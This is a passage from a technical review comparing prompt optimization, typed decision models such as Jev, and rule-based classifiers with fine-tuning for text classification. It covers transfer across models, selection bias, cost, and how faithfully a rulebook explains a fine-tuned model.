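Neither GEPA nor SkillOpt improved the score on HotpotQA, where GEPA had originally gained 20 points with a system that searched Wikipedia. Giummarra and colleagues instead gave the model ten paragraphs that included the relevant ones, and a one-line prompt worked well. With Qwen, GEPA tried other prompts and returned that line unchanged. SkillOpt reported a gain of 15.6 points with Qwen, but its advice lowered the score on new questions by 3.2 points. With DeepSeek, SkillOpt's one accepted edit told the model to include qualifying phrases, as in "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the expected answer was "8,211". The longer answers matched the expected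 wording less closely, and the score fell by 6.2 points. The team ran one search for each combination of model, method and task in the main experiment, so another run might have produced a different edit.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for kinds of edit that tend to help or hurt. They collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from searches with MIPROv2 and recorded how accuracy changed within each pair. For each kind of edit, they compared pairs that contained it with pairs that did not, giving the pairs weights to allow for differences such as the earlier prompt's length and accuracy. Four associations remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons:

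| Edit | Tasks | Associated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adds redundant or irrelevant material | Step-by-step manipulation | −6.0 points |
| Asks the model to monitor its reasoning | Step-by-step manipulation | +6.2 points |
| Adds directives such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Asks for brevity or simplicity | Logic | −8.3 points |

These are correlations from searches that often changed several things at once. For example, an optimizer may add directives mainly when a prompt is already failing. The mathematics result came mostly from one data set, MultiArith. Another 17,708 pairs from GEPA and a method called TextGrad showed similar patterns for simple features such as word count, but Gong and Wen treat these pairs only as supporting evidence. All the tasks tested reasoning, so the phone company can learn little from the table about how to write rules for sorting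 messages.

### Whether an optimized prompt works on another model

A company that replaces its model every few months also needs to know whether the prompt will keep its advantage. Results from Agrawal and colleagues suggest that it can. When they moved GEPA's prompts from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini, the prompts improved scores by 27.7 points on HotpotQA but by an average of 5.3 on the other five tasks.

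In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) concluded that optimized prompts are highly model-specific. They used a simplified GEPA to develop prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 for algebra proofs and science questions, then tried them on GPT-5.4-mini, GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A handwritten prompt scored higher in three of the six combinations of model and test. However, every reported score is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that each test had 36 problems. If so, the handwritten prompt led by one problem in each of those three cases. Compared with GEPA's own starting prompt, the optimized prompt scored higher in four combinations and the same in two. The results are therefore weak evidence against transfer.

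Part of the disagreement comes from comparing transferred prompts with different baselines. A transferred prompt may beat the new model's starting prompt and still do worse than a prompt developed on that model, as GEPA's prompts did on average on GPT-4.1 Mini. Prompts developed on DeepSeek-V3 in *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 as well, but generally less than they helped DeepSeek. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) reports that most prompts developed on Qwen3-8B helped models from other families. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models improved accuracy on chess puzzles, 16 reduced it and two made no difference.

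Prompts optimized for one model sometimes perform much worse on another. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) developed separate grammar-correction prompts for Qwen, GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 with the original prompt, 52.3 with its own optimized prompt, and 23.6 with the one developed for Gemini. In *APO-DD* (2026), where the task was to separate interleaved conversations, some prompts that had helped Qwen3.5-9B put Gemma-4-12B below its starting score.

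The results for classification are less encouraging. In the ANLI experiment, prompts developed for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4%. Marchenko and Somov tested the four prompts that had significantly improved the initially worst group on Gemma on two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains carried over. One MultiNLI prompt caused a significant loss on both models, and another did so on GPT-4o-mini. Luck in the original selection could explain why gains shrink towards zero, but not the significant losses.

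A likely reason is that some prompts correct a bias of the model they were developed on. If Gemma labels too few comments toxic, a prompt can help by making it label more, but the same prompt may make another model label too many. On CivilComments, the 25 optimized prompts shifted the balance between the classes, and these shifts correlated at only 0.28 between Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, although they were almost perfectly repeatable within each model. Prompts that supply missing information, such as what to search for in HotpotQA, should help more models. Either way, the company should rerun its test whenever it changes the model.

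### Fine-tuning under the same test

Fine-tuning results also vary with the random initial weights of a new classification head, the random order of the training examples, and the choice of learning rate and stopping point. Marchenko and Somov cite earlier work showing that random seeds and data sampling affect the conclusions of benchmark studies in general.

Choosing among fine-tuned models creates the same selection bias. If the company tries four learning rates with three random seeds each, and saves three versions of the model during each run, it has 36 classifiers to choose from. If all 36 are equally accurate and any two differ in correctness on 10% of messages, the one that scores best on 500 messages will look about 2.1 points better than it is, as with 36 prompts.

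None of these repeated-search studies included a fine-tuned model, so they do not show whether prompt optimization or fine-tuning varies more between runs. A fair comparison would require running both methods several times, selecting each winner on the same validation messages, and reporting the average and spread of scores on messages neither method had used.

Accuracy can vary widely between runs of the same prompt optimizer. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) reimplemented GEPA and ran it five times with GPT-4o mini on arithmetic, using 30 training problems and 50 test problems. Accuracy averaged 34.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points, while the starting prompt scored 62.4%. The low average may not be typical, because the experiment was small and didn't use the official GEPA program, and Hu and Tang found almost no change on similar problems. But if prompt optimization and fine-tuning both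 had a standard deviation of 7 points, the difference between one run of each would have a standard error of 9.9 points. With five runs of each, the standard error would still be 4.4 points, so a 5-point lead for either method could easily be due to chance.

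## Prompted models compared with fine-tuned classifiers

Studies that include fine-tuned models usually compare a large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one. On text classification, the fine-tuned model has performed better in most of these comparisons. But the two sides often differ in model size, the number of labelled examples and the care put into the prompt, and each of these can change the result.

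### Small trained models against GPT-4

In 2021, researchers measured how many labelled examples a prompt is worth. They fine-tuned models on many classification tasks, either with a new classification head or with a prompt that the model answered with a word, and kept other conditions equal. The prompt was often worth hundreds of labelled examples, so a description of the task can partly replace labels. Because both versions changed the weights, the experiment did not test whether a prompt can replace fine-tuning.

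Once models could follow instructions, researchers could use them to classify text without fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compares GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all given zero-shot prompts, with five fine-tuned models of 125 to 435 million weights, including RoBERTa. Fine-tuning used about 1,000 to 7,800 labelled texts, depending on the task. The table gives accuracy in percent, along with the score from always choosing the most common class.

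| Task | Most common class | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this news about the US economy positive? | 73 | 87 | 86 | 92 |
| Does this tweet support Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court? | 50 | 58 | 61 | 94 |
| Does this German political text express anger? | 71 | 20 | 15 | 89 |
| How strongly does this party oppose the EU? | 83 | 38 | 26 | 92 |

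The best fine-tuned model scored highest in all four comparisons, but the prompts for three of the tasks had serious problems. The tweet prompt asked for the stance "towards the given text" without mentioning Kavanaugh. A tweet attacking his opponents supports him, but a model could easily label it negative if the prompt doesn't name him.

On the anger task, the prompted models did worse than labelling every text as angry, which would have been right 29% of the time. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time and Claude 15%. Reversing every answer would have raised these scores to 80% and 85%, close to those of the fine-tuned models. Apparently the models could tell the two classes apart, but the labels were swapped. Bucher and Martini instead take the low scores as a sign that prompting fails on specialized tasks.

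On the EU task, the human coders put demands to reform EU policy in the middle class, which contained 83% of the texts, but the prompt called that class "Pro-Leave demands". A model that took the name literally would have misclassified a party that wanted reform but not exit. The economic news task is therefore the fairest of the four. There the best fine-tuned model led GPT-4 by 5 points, and XLNet, another fine-tuned model, scored 6 points below it.

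Bucher and Martini also trained RoBERTa-large on 50 to 1,000 examples. Most of the improvement came with the first 200 or so, and the gains levelled off between 200 and 500. They point out that anyone using a zero-shot prompt professionally also needs labelled data to check it. A company that has collected a few hundred labels for a reliable test therefore has almost enough to fine-tune a small model on two or three classes.

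### Eight languages and up to 60 classes

In *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on 32 data sets covering four tasks in eight languages. They prompted GPT-4 and three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights with a single English prompt that listed the classes. They also fine-tuned a small model on ten examples per class, and several models on all the labeled examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the languages.

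| Task | Classes | All training labels, per language | GPT-4, prompted | Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | Small model, 10 labels per class | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 1,839 | 66 | 60 | 51 | 60 |
| Topic of Bible verses | 6 | 860 | 52 | 35 | 58 | 64 |
| Domain of voice commands | 18 | 12,000 | 63 | 59 | 72 | 90 |
| Intent of voice commands | 60 | 12,000 | 66 | 53 | 67 | 86 |

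On sentiment, GPT-4 beat every trained classifier on average, as did Aya-Expanse, a prompted open model with only 8 billion weights. On the other three tasks, classifiers trained on all the labels were clearly better. The number of labels alone can't explain this, because fine-tuning still helped on the Bible task, which had the fewest. The sentiment classes (positive, negative and neutral) need little explanation, whereas a model has to infer how the Bible data set distinguishes "faith" from "grace".

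The table includes Qwen2.5-7B both prompted and fine-tuned, which allows something close to a same-model comparison. Fine-tuning made almost no difference on sentiment and added 29 to 33 points elsewhere. Part of that gain may come from format, because the prompted models sometimes added explanations to their answers, and Vajjala and Shimangaud counted these as errors. Some open models did this in up to 10% of cases. They also tried only one prompt, so a better description of the classes might have narrowed the gap.

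### Replacing published classifiers with a prompted model

Both of those studies used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested models from autumn 2026 with prompts based on each task's own definitions. They took 24 recent papers from leading language-processing conferences and replaced the model that produced each paper's predictions with a prompted model.

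Their main replacement was Jev, from the start-up TypeSafe AI. The company's founder, Almeida (2026), announced it in September in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*. Almeida had earlier worked at OpenAI on training language models to follow instructions. TypeSafe calls Jev a System One model, while Šuppa and Kopčan call it a typed decision model. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that a user sends a document and one or more questions, which can ask for a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a score on a scale. Jev reads the text and returns numbers rather than writing a reply.

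The phone company could send Jev a customer's message with a choice question whose options are billing, technical and cancellation, with a written description of each. Jev might return probabilities of 0.81 for billing, 0.04 for technical and 0.15 for cancellation. The question is a readable prompt, and since Jev can only choose among the options, it cannot lose accuracy by adding an explanation or returning a class that isn't listed.

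Šuppa and Kopčan chose the papers from 18,201 candidates before seeing any model's output, and deliberately included 15 that looked hard. They wrote each question from the paper's label definitions, its annotation guidelines or its own prompt for a language model. They kept each paper's metric and, where possible, its exact test data, but had to rebuild some test sets. This gave them 46 English test sets, each with a published score.

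Zero-shot Jev matched or beat the published score on 12 of the 46, counting a shortfall of up to 0.5 points as a match. On the median test set, it reached 86% of the published score. Its success depended mainly on what it was replacing:

| Type of test set | Test sets where Jev matched or beat the paper |
|---|---|
| The paper's method had not learned from the paper's labels | 8 of 8 |
| The paper's method had learned from the paper's labels | 4 of 38 |
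| Two possible labels | 5 of 6 |
| More than 300 possible labels | 0 of 5 |

Even the four successes against trained methods are modest. Two were against methods trained on only 5 or 50 examples per class. In the other two, Jev tied at 90.8 on labelling the role of each sentence in biomedical abstracts and led by 91.3 to 90.7 on sorting computer science abstracts by topic. But Jev matched or beat the papers' prompted language model baseline on 22 of the 30 test sets that had one, so the shortfalls are not due to Jev being an unusually weak prompted model.

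Three rival typed decision models, from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft, gave results similar to Jev's. Šuppa and Kopčan sorted each model's result on a test set into one of three groups, according to whether it reached the score of the paper's method, only that of the paper's prompted baseline, or neither. Each rival's result was in the same group as Jev's on 37 to 41 of the 45 test sets.

They also cite other 2026 work in which trained classifiers did best at recognizing what a user wants, provided their training had included the task's labels.

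### Rules that the labels leave out

Jev scored below the paper's method on 34 test sets. In 18 of these cases, Šuppa and Kopčan attribute the shortfall mainly to an annotation convention that the label's name does not express. In a set of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the author's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, compared with the annotators' 150. Four more shortfalls came from very long lists of labels, such as 737 techniques for attacking computer systems. On one of these sets, Jev ranked the correct technique first 44% of the time, compared with 77% for the trained method.

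If missing conventions cause the errors, stating those conventions should reduce them. Šuppa and Kopčan collected 65 sentences stating conventions, written by an automatic search that had seen labelled examples. Adding these sentences to the original questions raised scores by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). This supports their explanation, but the search's full results raised scores by 14.4 points, so stating the conventions accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The classification of causes also depends partly on judgement. A language model drafted it, and one of the researchers changed 7 of the 34 entries.

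These cases are like the phone company's rule that a disputed charge counts as billing, which a supervisor who knows it can write into the prompt. A fine-tuned model can learn a rule that nobody has written down, which is useful when the staff who sorted the messages followed habits they never discussed.

### The same 500 labels for both methods

Zero-shot Jev used no labeled examples, while most of the papers used thousands, or at least all that were available. For a fairer comparison on 13 tasks where zero-shot Jev had fallen short, Šuppa and Kopčan gave both methods the same 500 training examples, plus 376 to 1,000 validation examples for choosing the best version.

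For the prompted models, a search similar to GEPA chooses the questions but scores them differently. Jev's answers go into a logistic regression, a simple formula that weighs the numbers and produces the final label. The search keeps the questions whose answers work best in this formula, even if Jev's own first choice is often wrong. In 6 of the 13 tasks, the selected questions also included eight labelled examples similar to each input.

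The main fine-tuned classifiers were RoBERTa-large, with about 355 million weights, and DeBERTa-v3-large, with about 434 million. Šuppa and Kopčan also used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The table shows seven of the tasks, each scored with the original paper's metric.

| Task | Jev, zero-shot | Jev, optimized questions | Best small fine-tuned model | Qwen, Jev's optimized questions | Qwen, LoRA | Original paper |
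|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this life advice safe? | 78.4 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| What is this tweet's stance on a topic? | 60.7 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 71.9 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Why did the authors revise this sentence? | 66.7 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
| Does one statement imply another? | 76.8 | 82.4 | 85.9 | 76.4 | 85.9 | 92.4 |
| Which scientific field is this abstract from? | 52.9 | 55.7 | 55.1 | 55.2 | 56.9 | 56.7 |
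| How well organized is this essay? | 35.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 66.3 | 77.1 |
| In what order did two events happen? | 54.3 | 62.4 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 68.9 | 68.6 |

The small models failed on the last task, TB-Dense, where their three training runs scored between 23.1 and 41.5, all far below zero-shot Jev. On the other tasks, Jev with optimized questions averaged 0.4 points below the best small fine-tuned model, with a 90% interval from 1.6 points below to 0.9 above. With TB-Dense included, Jev was 2.0 points ahead. The figure without TB-Dense is probably a better guide for the phone company, which would notice such a failure on its validation messages and adjust the training.

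LoRA did better than both the optimized questions and the small fine-tuned models. It beat Jev's optimized questions by 3.7 points on average (95% interval 2.6 to 5.1), and was significantly ahead on 6 of the 13 tasks and significantly behind on none. Šuppa and Kopčan also calculated how much of the gap between zero-shot Jev and the original paper's results each method closed. On the life advice task, for instance, the gap was 18.1 points and the optimized questions gained 15.7, or 87% of it. The median share closed was 72% for optimized questions, 59% for the small fine-tuned models and 97% for LoRA.

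The researchers developed their prompt search over several rounds on eight of these tasks, including the test sets, so it could have overfit the benchmarks as well as the labels. They chose the other five tasks by a fixed rule after the search was final. The median on those five was again 72%, so the repeated development does not seem to have inflated the result.

### How much of the optimized system is readable

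The near-tie with small fine-tuned models is weaker evidence for readable prompts than it appears, because the classifier includes a logistic regression as well as a prompt. For example, the original question for TB-Dense included the annotators' rule to choose a specific order of events only if they were 80% confident that the writer intended it. The optimized question asks only when the second event occurs relative to the first, and a formula with 42 fitted numbers then turns Jev's answer into a label. The 80% rule is no longer stated in words, so an auditor reading the question would not find it.

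Šuppa and Kopčan also ran standard GEPA, which writes a prompt and takes Jev's answer as the label. On the eight tasks they used to develop their search, it closed a median of 35% of the gap. The shortfall depended heavily on the type of task. On four tasks about stance, hate speech, revisions and implied meaning, GEPA's prompts averaged 69.4 and the small fine-tuned models 71.8. On three essay-scoring tasks, the averages were 43.6 and 66.5. Jev tends not to give scores near the ends of a scale. A fitted formula can correct this, but a written instruction apparently could not.

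GEPA was at a disadvantage in this test because it ran only once per task and used a subset of 64 training examples, while the other search used 400. The 2.4-point deficit on the four ordinary classification tasks could therefore reflect a small real loss of accuracy or none. It is still the most direct estimate here of how much accuracy a company might lose by using a classifier written entirely in words, though it applies only to a comparison with small models.

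### The same model on both sides

Jev and RoBERTa differ in much more than how researchers adapted them, so Qwen3.8-27B gives a cleaner comparison. Šuppa and Kopčan fine-tuned it with LoRA and also had it answer Jev's optimized questions, refitting the logistic regression to its answers. The LoRA version scored higher on all 13 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Its lead averaged 6.1 points, or 4.7 without TB-Dense.

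This comparison uses the same model and the same labels for both methods, and it clearly favours fine-tuning. It may overstate the advantage, since the search chose the questions for Jev, and questions chosen for Qwen might have suited Qwen better. The logistic regression and the labelled examples in some prompts bias the comparison towards prompting, because they gave the prompted version help that a readable instruction alone would not have. The LoRA results come from a single training run per task, though fine-tuning led consistently across very different tasks.

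### Model size, prompt effort and contamination

Larger models improve fine-tuning as well as prompting. With the same 500 labels, LoRA on Qwen scored about 3 points higher on average, excluding TB-Dense, than the best small fine-tuned models. Comparing a huge prompted model with a small fine-tuned one therefore understates what fine-tuning can do, although it may reflect the choice facing a company without powerful hardware.

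The effect of model size on prompting is harder to isolate. When the two sizes of Cloudflare's typed decision model answered Jev's optimized questions, the version with 27 billion weights scored a median of 0.3 points below Jev, and the one with 9 billion scored 4.6 below. But Microsoft's model, which was trained from a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, was only 1.0 point below. Training a model specifically to make decisions can apparently make up for much of the difference in size. TypeSafe does not disclose Jev's size.

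Better wording can help as much as a larger model, even without training labels. Šuppa and Kopčan had a language model rewrite their original questions using only the task definition. The best rewritten question raised the score from 60.7 to 68.6 on the stance task and from 41.9 to 53.2 on hate speech. Rewriting made almost no difference on implied meaning, and on one essay task the score fell from 35.6 to 7.6, partly because the original question used score cutoffs fitted to labelled essays. Rewritten prompts therefore need testing before use.

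Contamination may also inflate a model's zero-shot score, if the model saw test examples and their labels during its original training. Vajjala and Shimangaud thought this was probably not a serious problem in their study, since prompted models scored below fully trained ones on every task except sentiment. But sentiment is the task for which they recommend prompting, so contamination could matter most there. Šuppa and Kopčan did not test for contamination, but they note that Cloudflare's larger model did much better than Jev on several test sets built from two public collections, on which its developers also report results.

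Contamination cannot easily explain why prompted models do worse than fine-tuned classifiers. If the prompted models' training data included some of the test answers, their true disadvantage against a classifier trained without those answers would be even larger. In the comparison within Qwen, any contamination would be present in both the prompted and the fine-tuned model.

### From no labels to thousands

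Fine-tuning is impossible without labels, and a prompt is often good enough for yes-or-no judgements and classes with self-explanatory names. Šuppa and Kopčan could not reliably predict which tasks a prompt would handle well enough. Zero-shot Jev matched the results of some papers whose definitions referred to detailed guidelines, but fell short of the results of many whose definitions did not.

A few labels can correct a model's general preference for some classes. Calibration, which adjusts the probability of each class without changing the question, closed 9% of the gap with 50 labels and 22% with 100, and more labels hardly helped. Refitting the logistic regression needs more labels. On the seven tasks whose questions contained no labelled examples, refitting did not help with 50 labels, but it closed 10% of the gap with 100, 42% with 250 and 57% with 400. These figures overstate what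 a few labels can achieve, because the search had already used all 500 labels to find the questions.

The number of labeled examples fine-tuning needs also depends on the number of classes. Bucher and Martini saw gains level off near 200 examples with two or three classes, but with 60 classes, 200 examples would be only about three per class. In Vajjala and Shimangaud's voice command experiments, a small model fine-tuned on ten examples per class, or 600 in all, matched zero-shot GPT-4. Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 12,000 examples, was 20 points ahead.

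Even with 500 labels, LoRA scored below the published results on some tasks. On implied meaning, LoRA scored 85.9 and the original paper's method, trained on the full data, scored 92.4. On essay organization, the scores were 66.3 and 77.1, although the researchers had to make their own split of the essays. Prompts scored even lower than LoRA on these tasks, so the shortage of labels accounts for part of the gap between a prompt and the published result.

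These results suggest that fine-tuning a large open model would probably be the most accurate option for the phone company, which has three classes and 5,000 sorted messages. How much more accurate it would be than a good prompt depends on whether staff have written down the rules they follow. Most of the texts in these studies are short, like the company's messages, so the results may not carry over to long documents, which researchers have used to test written rulebooks.

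### Cost per prediction

Jev's median cost in the zero-shot tests by Šuppa and Kopčan was $0.05 per 1,000 items. Willison gives the launch price as $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, so the cost depends on the length of the message and the question. On TB-Dense, optimization shortened the input from 1,030 tokens to 615, which would cut the cost by about 40%. Adding labelled examples to every question raises the cost.

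The search for better questions cost a median of $1.66 and took 11 minutes. Fine-tuning a small model took about 22 minutes on a graphics processor, and fine-tuning Qwen with LoRA took about 62 minutes on an H100, a data-centre processor. Each of these steps is done only once. Šuppa and Kopčan did not report what the fine-tuned models cost per prediction or measure how quickly any of the models answered. Almeida says that Jev is about 100 times faster and more efficient than existing language models, but that comparison does not cover small fine-tuned classifiers.

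How fast a fine-tuned model runs depends greatly on its size. Vajjala and Shimangaud describe predictions from their fine-tuned BERT model as fast, while the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B took about three hours. Bucher and Martini add that a company can run a small model on its own computers and save an exact copy of it. A commercial model can change without notice, and even an unchanged one may give different answers to the same request. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev identical requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed, nearly all of them on items where its reported confidence was low.

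The company could use those confidence scores to pass doubtful messages to its staff. On three of six test sets where Jev had been less accurate than the original paper, it usually matched the paper's accuracy when it answered only the items it was most confident about (41% to 87% of the total). But the published scores cover every item, and a fine-tuned classifier would also be more accurate if it could skip the hard ones.

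## Classifiers built from written rules

When a long prompt misclassifies a message, it is often hard to tell which sentence caused the error. A rulebook divides the instructions into separate decision rules, so a person can test and correct one rule at a time. Researchers have also tried rulebooks on contracts and hospital records, which are much longer than the texts in most comparisons so far.

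The approach grew out of verbalized machine learning (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024), in which training changes only a readable text, rather than numbers as in ordinary training. One language model applies the text to each input, and another rewrites it. Xiao and colleagues list three advantages: people can add their prior knowledge in words, the rewriting model can change the type of model the text describes during training, and it can explain each change. GEPA and similar optimizers also train a text, but they treat it as a single block.

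### Rules that fire or abstain

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EXTC, a system that begins by learning a rulebook. Each rule has a target class. A language model reads the input with one rule at a time and decides whether that rule fires or abstains. If rules for different classes fire, the input goes to whichever of those classes ranks highest in a fixed order of priority. If no rule fires, it goes to a default class, which ranks lowest.

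Suppose the phone company makes billing the default, ranks technical above it and puts cancellation at the top. It has three rules:

- Rule 1 (technical) fires if the customer reports a loss of service.
- Rule 2 (technical) fires if the customer wants help setting up equipment.
- Rule 3 (cancellation) fires if the customer talks about leaving.

| Message | Correct class | Rules that fire | Result |
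|---|---|---|---|
| Why did my bill go up? | Billing | None | Billing |
| No signal since the storm | Technical | 1 | Technical |
| How do I connect my new router? | Technical | 2 | Technical |
| My line has been down for a week, so end my contract | Cancellation | 1 and 3 | Cancellation |
| You charged me twice, fix it or I'm leaving | Billing | 3 | Cancellation (wrong) |
| Your app won't let me log in | Technical | None | Billing (wrong) |

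In a chain of "if" and "else if" rules, the tenth rule applies only when the first nine do not, so a reader has to keep all ten in mind. In this kind of rulebook, each rule contains its whole condition, and the reader needs to know only the order of the classes. One carelessly written rule can still cause many errors, because when a cancellation rule matches wrongly, no number of matching technical rules can override it.

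### Learning from wrong firings and missed cases

EXTC starts with no rules, so it initially assigns every input to the default class. It then works through six batches of 30 labelled examples and handles two kinds of mistake differently.

Rule 3 fired wrongly on the message about the double charge. A language model compares the rule with the message and proposes an exception, and another call rewrites the rule so that it no longer applies when a customer threatens to leave unless the company corrects a charge. The message about the app is a missed case, because no rule fired and the default was wrong. The model describes what the rules overlook and writes a new technical rule about problems with the company's app.

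The original Rule 3 stays in a pool with the revised version and the new rule, so the pool now holds five rules. EXTC next looks for the subset, of at most eight rules, with the highest value of

macro-F1 − λ × (number of rules) / (number of validation examples)

With λ = 1 and 400 validation examples, the penalty for each extra rule is 0.0025, so a rule is worth adding only if it raises macro-F1 by more than 0.25 percentage points.

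This search needs relatively few model calls because each rule's decision is independent of the others. The model reads each rule with each validation example once, and the program stores the answers. A pool of 30 rules would need 12,000 model calls. Those 30 rules can form about 8.7 million different rulebooks of up to eight rules, and the program can score any of them from the stored answers without another call. It scores only some of them, extending the 15 most promising subsets one rule at a time. An optimizer that treats the prompt as one block has to run the model again for every version it scores.

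The resulting rulebooks had only five rules for contracts, two for conference papers and four for hospital patients, but the individual rules were long. One predicts that a patient will return to hospital if their cancer or transplant is unstable, then lists five kinds of exception and four worked examples. A doctor could check every line. A rule for conference papers is easier to misread, because it is titled "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique" but rejects the paper when it applies. Zhou and colleagues note that the title, which a language model wrote, describes the exceptions rather than the rule.

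### Rulebooks against fine-tuning on long documents

Zhou and colleagues tested the rulebooks on three tasks. In ContractNLI, the classifier decides whether a confidentiality agreement supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. In ICLR Review, it reads the reviewers' comments on a paper and predicts whether the conference accepted it. In MIMIC Readmission, it reads a hospital discharge summary and predicts whether the patient will be readmitted. The average text length ranges from 2,185 to 3,209 tokens across the tasks. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

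| Method | Model that classifies | ContractNLI | ICLR Review | MIMIC Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Qwen3-4B | 0.668 | 0.707 | 0.517 |
| Rulebook | Qwen3-4B | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.561 |
| Fine-tuning on labels | Qwen3-4B | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 |
| Zero-shot prompt | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| MIPROv2 | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.753 | 0.779 | 0.541 |
| GEPA | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.450 |
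| Rulebook | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |

On the same model, Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning beat the rulebook by 21, 14 and 7 points on the three tasks. Some of that gap is probably due more to the model's size than to the rules being readable. The model has only 4 billion weights, and on two of the tasks it did worse with a rulebook than with a plain prompt. A small model may be unable to apply a rule with five exceptions to a document of several pages.

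Using the rules, the larger gpt-4.1-mini came within 6, 3 and 3 points of the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. This comparison favors the rules, because they were used with a larger model and the team did not test a fine-tuned gpt-4.1-mini.

Fine-tuning also had at least 12 times as many labeled examples. It used between 7,191 and 8,552 for training, while the rule search used 580 in total, 180 for training and 400 for validation. Although the Qwen3-4B comparison used the same model for both methods, it therefore does not show how much of the gap would remain if both had 580 examples. When Šuppa and Kopčan gave both methods the same 500 labels on a larger Qwen model, fine-tuning led by about 6 points.

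The gap on Qwen3-4B was smallest for hospital readmission, where even fine-tuning scored only 0.630. A discharge summary cannot determine whether a patient will come back, so the labels are noisy, and Rudin expects simple models to lose the least accuracy on noisy problems. But three tasks are too few to confirm the pattern, and it is weaker with gpt-4.1-mini, where ICLR Review had the smallest gap.

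It is also unclear whether the rule structure itself improved accuracy. The rulebook matched GEPA on ContractNLI and was half a point ahead on ICLR Review. Its large lead on MIMIC Readmission may come from the different search objectives. The rule search maximized macro-F1, while GEPA and MIPROv2 maximized accuracy. Because only 22% of those patients were readmitted, maximizing accuracy favors prompts that predict nearly everyone will stay out of hospital.

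On a fourth task, LIAR, the rulebook scored slightly higher than fine-tuning. LIAR is a collection of short political statements that fact-checkers have rated for truthfulness. Rules raised gpt-4.1-mini's macro-F1 from 0.568 to 0.644, while Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on about 10,000 labels scored 0.637. The test set has 1,283 statements and each result comes from a single run, so the two methods are effectively tied. Again, the rules were given to the larger model.

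### What the rulebook explains once the model stops reading it

Writing the rulebook is only the first stage of EXTC. In the second stage, gpt-4.1-mini reads the rulebook with each training document, writes out its reasoning and gives a label. It has up to four attempts, and the program keeps the first one that ends in the correct label. Qwen3-4B then learns, through LoRA, to produce the same reasoning and label from the document alone. In the third stage, reinforcement learning rewards Qwen3-4B for correct labels. This stage uses a version of GRPO that skips documents on which all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, because they provide no training signal.

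The final model scored 0.851 on ContractNLI, 0.825 on ICLR Review and 0.652 on MIMIC Readmission. It matched or slightly beat a model fine-tuned on labels alone, and unlike that model, it writes out its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues put the cost of classifying 1,000 contracts at $0.16, compared with $1.14 for a zero-shot prompt on gpt-4.1-mini.

The final model is never given the rulebook, however. Its accuracy comes from changed weights, so it is a fine-tuned model accompanied by a rulebook and doesn't show that readable rules can match fine-tuning. The rules did help in training, but mostly on one task. When the team repeated the later stages without a rulebook, the scores were 0.846, 0.817 and 0.607, within a point of the full system on two tasks and 4.5 points lower on MIMIC Readmission.

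Zhou and colleagues present the rulebook as a global explanation of the classifier. To test this, they compared the final model's labels with those gpt-4.1-mini gave when it applied the rules. The two agreed on 84.6% of contracts, 89.5% of papers and 87.1% of patients. Any two accurate classifiers will agree on some inputs. On a two-class task, two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of inputs if their errors were unrelated. The observed figures are well above that, but any two models tend to fail on the same hard cases, which also raises agreement. A better baseline would be the agreement between the rulebook and a model trained without it. Zhou and colleagues trained such a model but don't report how often it agreed with the rulebook.

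When the final model and the rulebook disagreed, the model was right about twice as often. Its accuracy advantage therefore comes entirely from inputs where the rulebook describes its decision incorrectly. An auditor who relied on the rulebook would be wrong about the model's decision on roughly one input in eight.

Editing the rulebook also doesn't directly change the final model. If a hospital deleted the rule about cancer patients, the model would classify as before until someone repeated the later stages. The whole process cost about $39 to $50 in model calls and took three to six hours on four H100 processors. The written reasoning doesn't identify the rules either, because gpt-4.1-mini was instructed not to name them. Checking whether such reasoning is faithful to the model's actual decision requires separate tests.

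An organisation can stop after the first stage and use a model to apply the rules to every document. It would pay for one call per rule for each document and, judging by these results, lose a few points of macro-F1, but edits to the rules would take effect immediately.

### Rules for the classes a model confuses

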